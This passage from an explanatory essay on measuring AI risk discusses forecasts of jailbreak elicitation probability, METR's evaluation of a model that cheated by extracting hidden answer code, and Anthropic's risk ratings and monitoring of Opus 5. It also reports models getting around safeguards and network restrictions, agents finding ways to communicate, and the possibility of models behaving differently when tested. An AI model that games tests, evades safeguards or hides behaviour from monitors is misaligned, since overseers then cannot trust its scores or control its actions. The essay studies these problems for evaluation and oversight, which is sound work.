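The researchers then extend the line to values of *n* larger than those tested. They expect a straight line because of *extreme value theory*, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. If the line stays straight, each tenfold increase in the number of requests divides −ln *p* by the same factor. Suppose that factor is 2 for a test of 1,000 requests.

| Requests at least this dangerous | Elicitation probability | Source |
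|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test requests would very probably see no failures. But the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 requests would cause a failure about one time in ten.

The developer can also calculate the probability of at least one failure, which Jones and colleagues call the *aggregate risk*:

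$$1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

As with the chatbot that harmed someone in one of every million interactions, this can be high even if no single request is dangerous.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. The average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too optimistic in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the scores. They also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power or avoid shutdown in multiple-choice questions, though a model's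 answers may not match what it does as an agent.

The method replaces an assumption about the failure rate with one about the shape of the curve. Like Ruth, Jones and colleagues also assume that the test requests and the real ones come from the same source. Suppose one request in 50,000 is of an unanticipated kind that always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 requests has a 98% chance of containing none of them, in which case the ten highest scores would give no warning. The chance of at least one appearing in 100,000 uses is 86%. People who want to misuse a model also change their requests when the first ones fail, which no fixed sample captures.

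Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurements after release. The developer could then measure real requests, check whether the line still fits, and see the highest elicitation probability rising before a failure occurs.

### A result that depends on the scoring rule

Scoring a test also requires assumptions. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

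| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Each interval is calculated under one scoring rule, so it leaves out uncertainty about which rule to use. Someone who saw only the first row would think 71 hours very unlikely.

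Each rule for scoring cheating measures something different. A manager who wants to know how much work she can trust the model to do without cheating should count cheating as failure. This may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the same tasks properly. Counting cheating as success measures whether the model can get a passing score by any means, which often reflects flaws in the test more than the model's ability. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

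METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so the conclusion depends partly on information from the company being assessed. OpenAI also had to approve the publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

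METR found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, since it suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also detect something worse. METR also said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults. The number of faults detected is the number that occur multiplied by the chance of detecting each. If detected faults fall from 10 per 1,000 tasks to 1, the model may have improved tenfold, or the chance of detection may have fallen from 50% to 5%. To tell the difference, testers need a separate check on the monitoring, such as planting known faults and counting how many it detects.

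### What "very low" means

Anthropic rates the risks of its models in words. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model on 24 July, calls the overall *alignment risk* very low. Alignment risk is the risk from a model that acts against its developers' intentions. Other ratings from the same summer use similar words with different qualifications.

In May, Anthropic (2026) said that catastrophic risks from Claude Opus 4.8 "remain low given our current mitigations". Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the risk "very low" but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, the alignment rating for Opus 5 came with a similar caveat.

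| Model | Risk | Rating | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Catastrophic risks | low | with current safeguards |
| Sonnet 5 | Alignment | very low | higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| Opus 5 | Alignment | very low | higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| Opus 5 | Help with known chemical or biological weapons | low but not negligible | with safeguards in place |

The qualifications show that one label can cover different levels of risk. If "very low" meant anything below 1%, a risk could grow from 0.01% to 0.9% without changing its label. Unlike the IPCC's terms, these ratings do not specify a range of probabilities, but they avoid the false precision of a figure like 0.03%, which nobody could defend for a risk of this kind.

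Anthropic bases its risk rating for Opus 5 mainly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated very low. Opus 5 is no more capable overall, and tests found no new worrying tendencies. As in the *Reactor Safety Study*, a comparison is more reliable than an absolute figure, but it supports only the claim that Opus 5 is about as safe as Fable 5. If Anthropic was wrong about Fable 5, or if both models recognise the same tests, the new rating has the same error.

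Anthropic also monitored its staff's use of Opus 5. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model tried to get around safeguards or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic says the model did this to complete the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. A million completions could therefore include nearly 100 such attempts. The figure counts only what the monitoring caught, so the uncertainty about detection that METR described applies here too.

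A rating also depends on what information was available when it was made. Anthropic published the Opus 5 card on 24 July, the day it identified the three incidents in its cyber tests, and disclosed the incidents six days later. One involved Mythos 5, the model whose rate of misbehaviour the card compares with that of Opus 5. The incidents don't show that the rating was wrong, but they are relevant to it, and the card's first readers didn't know about them.

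### Writing the assumptions down

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and states the evidence and assumptions for each, so a reader who doubts the conclusion can look for the step that fails.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued in a similar way about sabotage by its models. One numbered claim concerns what earlier models and training incentives would lead people to expect, another concerns the results of alignment tests, and a third is that the models could not have undermined those tests. The report discusses evaluation awareness under the third claim, so new evidence that a model recognises most tests would weaken that part of the argument. If the report had only rated the risk "very low", it would be hard to say how the same evidence should change the rating.

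The main claim of a safety case, such as "deploying this system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", is usually either true or false. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines how confident a decision-maker should be that such a claim is true. It applies the Assurance 2.0 method to an argument that a model cannot give criminals much help with cyberattacks. Assessors using this method check that the argument is logically sound and complete, and can express their confidence in the main claim as a probability. This can show a developer which doubts matter most and when it has done enough work.

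The invoice agent shows how such a calculation might go. Ruth's main claim is that the agent makes fewer than two wrongful payments per 1,000 invoices. After 1,000 clean tests, her doubt about this is 13.5%, provided that live use is like the test. She has a further 5% doubt about whether live invoices match the test invoices. Suppose she also puts a 5% probability on the agent being more careful when it detects a test. The claim holds if none of these doubts is justified, and the probability of that is at least one minus their sum:

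$$1 - (0.135 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.765$$

She can therefore be at least 76.5% confident, even if the doubts are connected. With 3,000 clean tests, the first doubt falls to about 0.2%, and her confidence rises to about 90%. More tests of the same kind would barely raise it further. She should instead look at the live invoices or find out whether the agent recognises tests.

Ruth's 5% for evaluation awareness is a guess, and she has little to base it on because the evidence about how models respond to tests is mixed. Her sum also covers only the doubts on her list, and it quickly becomes useless as the list grows. With 20 doubts of 5% each, the total would be 100%, and she could not guarantee any confidence. A safety case for an agent therefore needs either a short list of assumptions or very strong evidence for each one.

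Assumptions can also fail even when they are written down. Anthropic had stated in its prompts that the models had no internet access, but nobody had checked every route to the internet before the tests began. The earliest incident was in April, about three months before the company found the error. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, proposes that organisations using AI agents track each assumption, withdraw the claims that depend on it when it fails, and measure how long this takes. Dykstra also recommends keeping a register of what remains unknown and naming a person responsible for each part of the system that nobody fully understands.

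A register of assumptions could have included the entry "the agents cannot contact one another", with an instruction to stop the test if this proved false. The staff who traced the alert on 27 June to a message board would then have had a written reason to stop. The register would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from finding a way to communicate.
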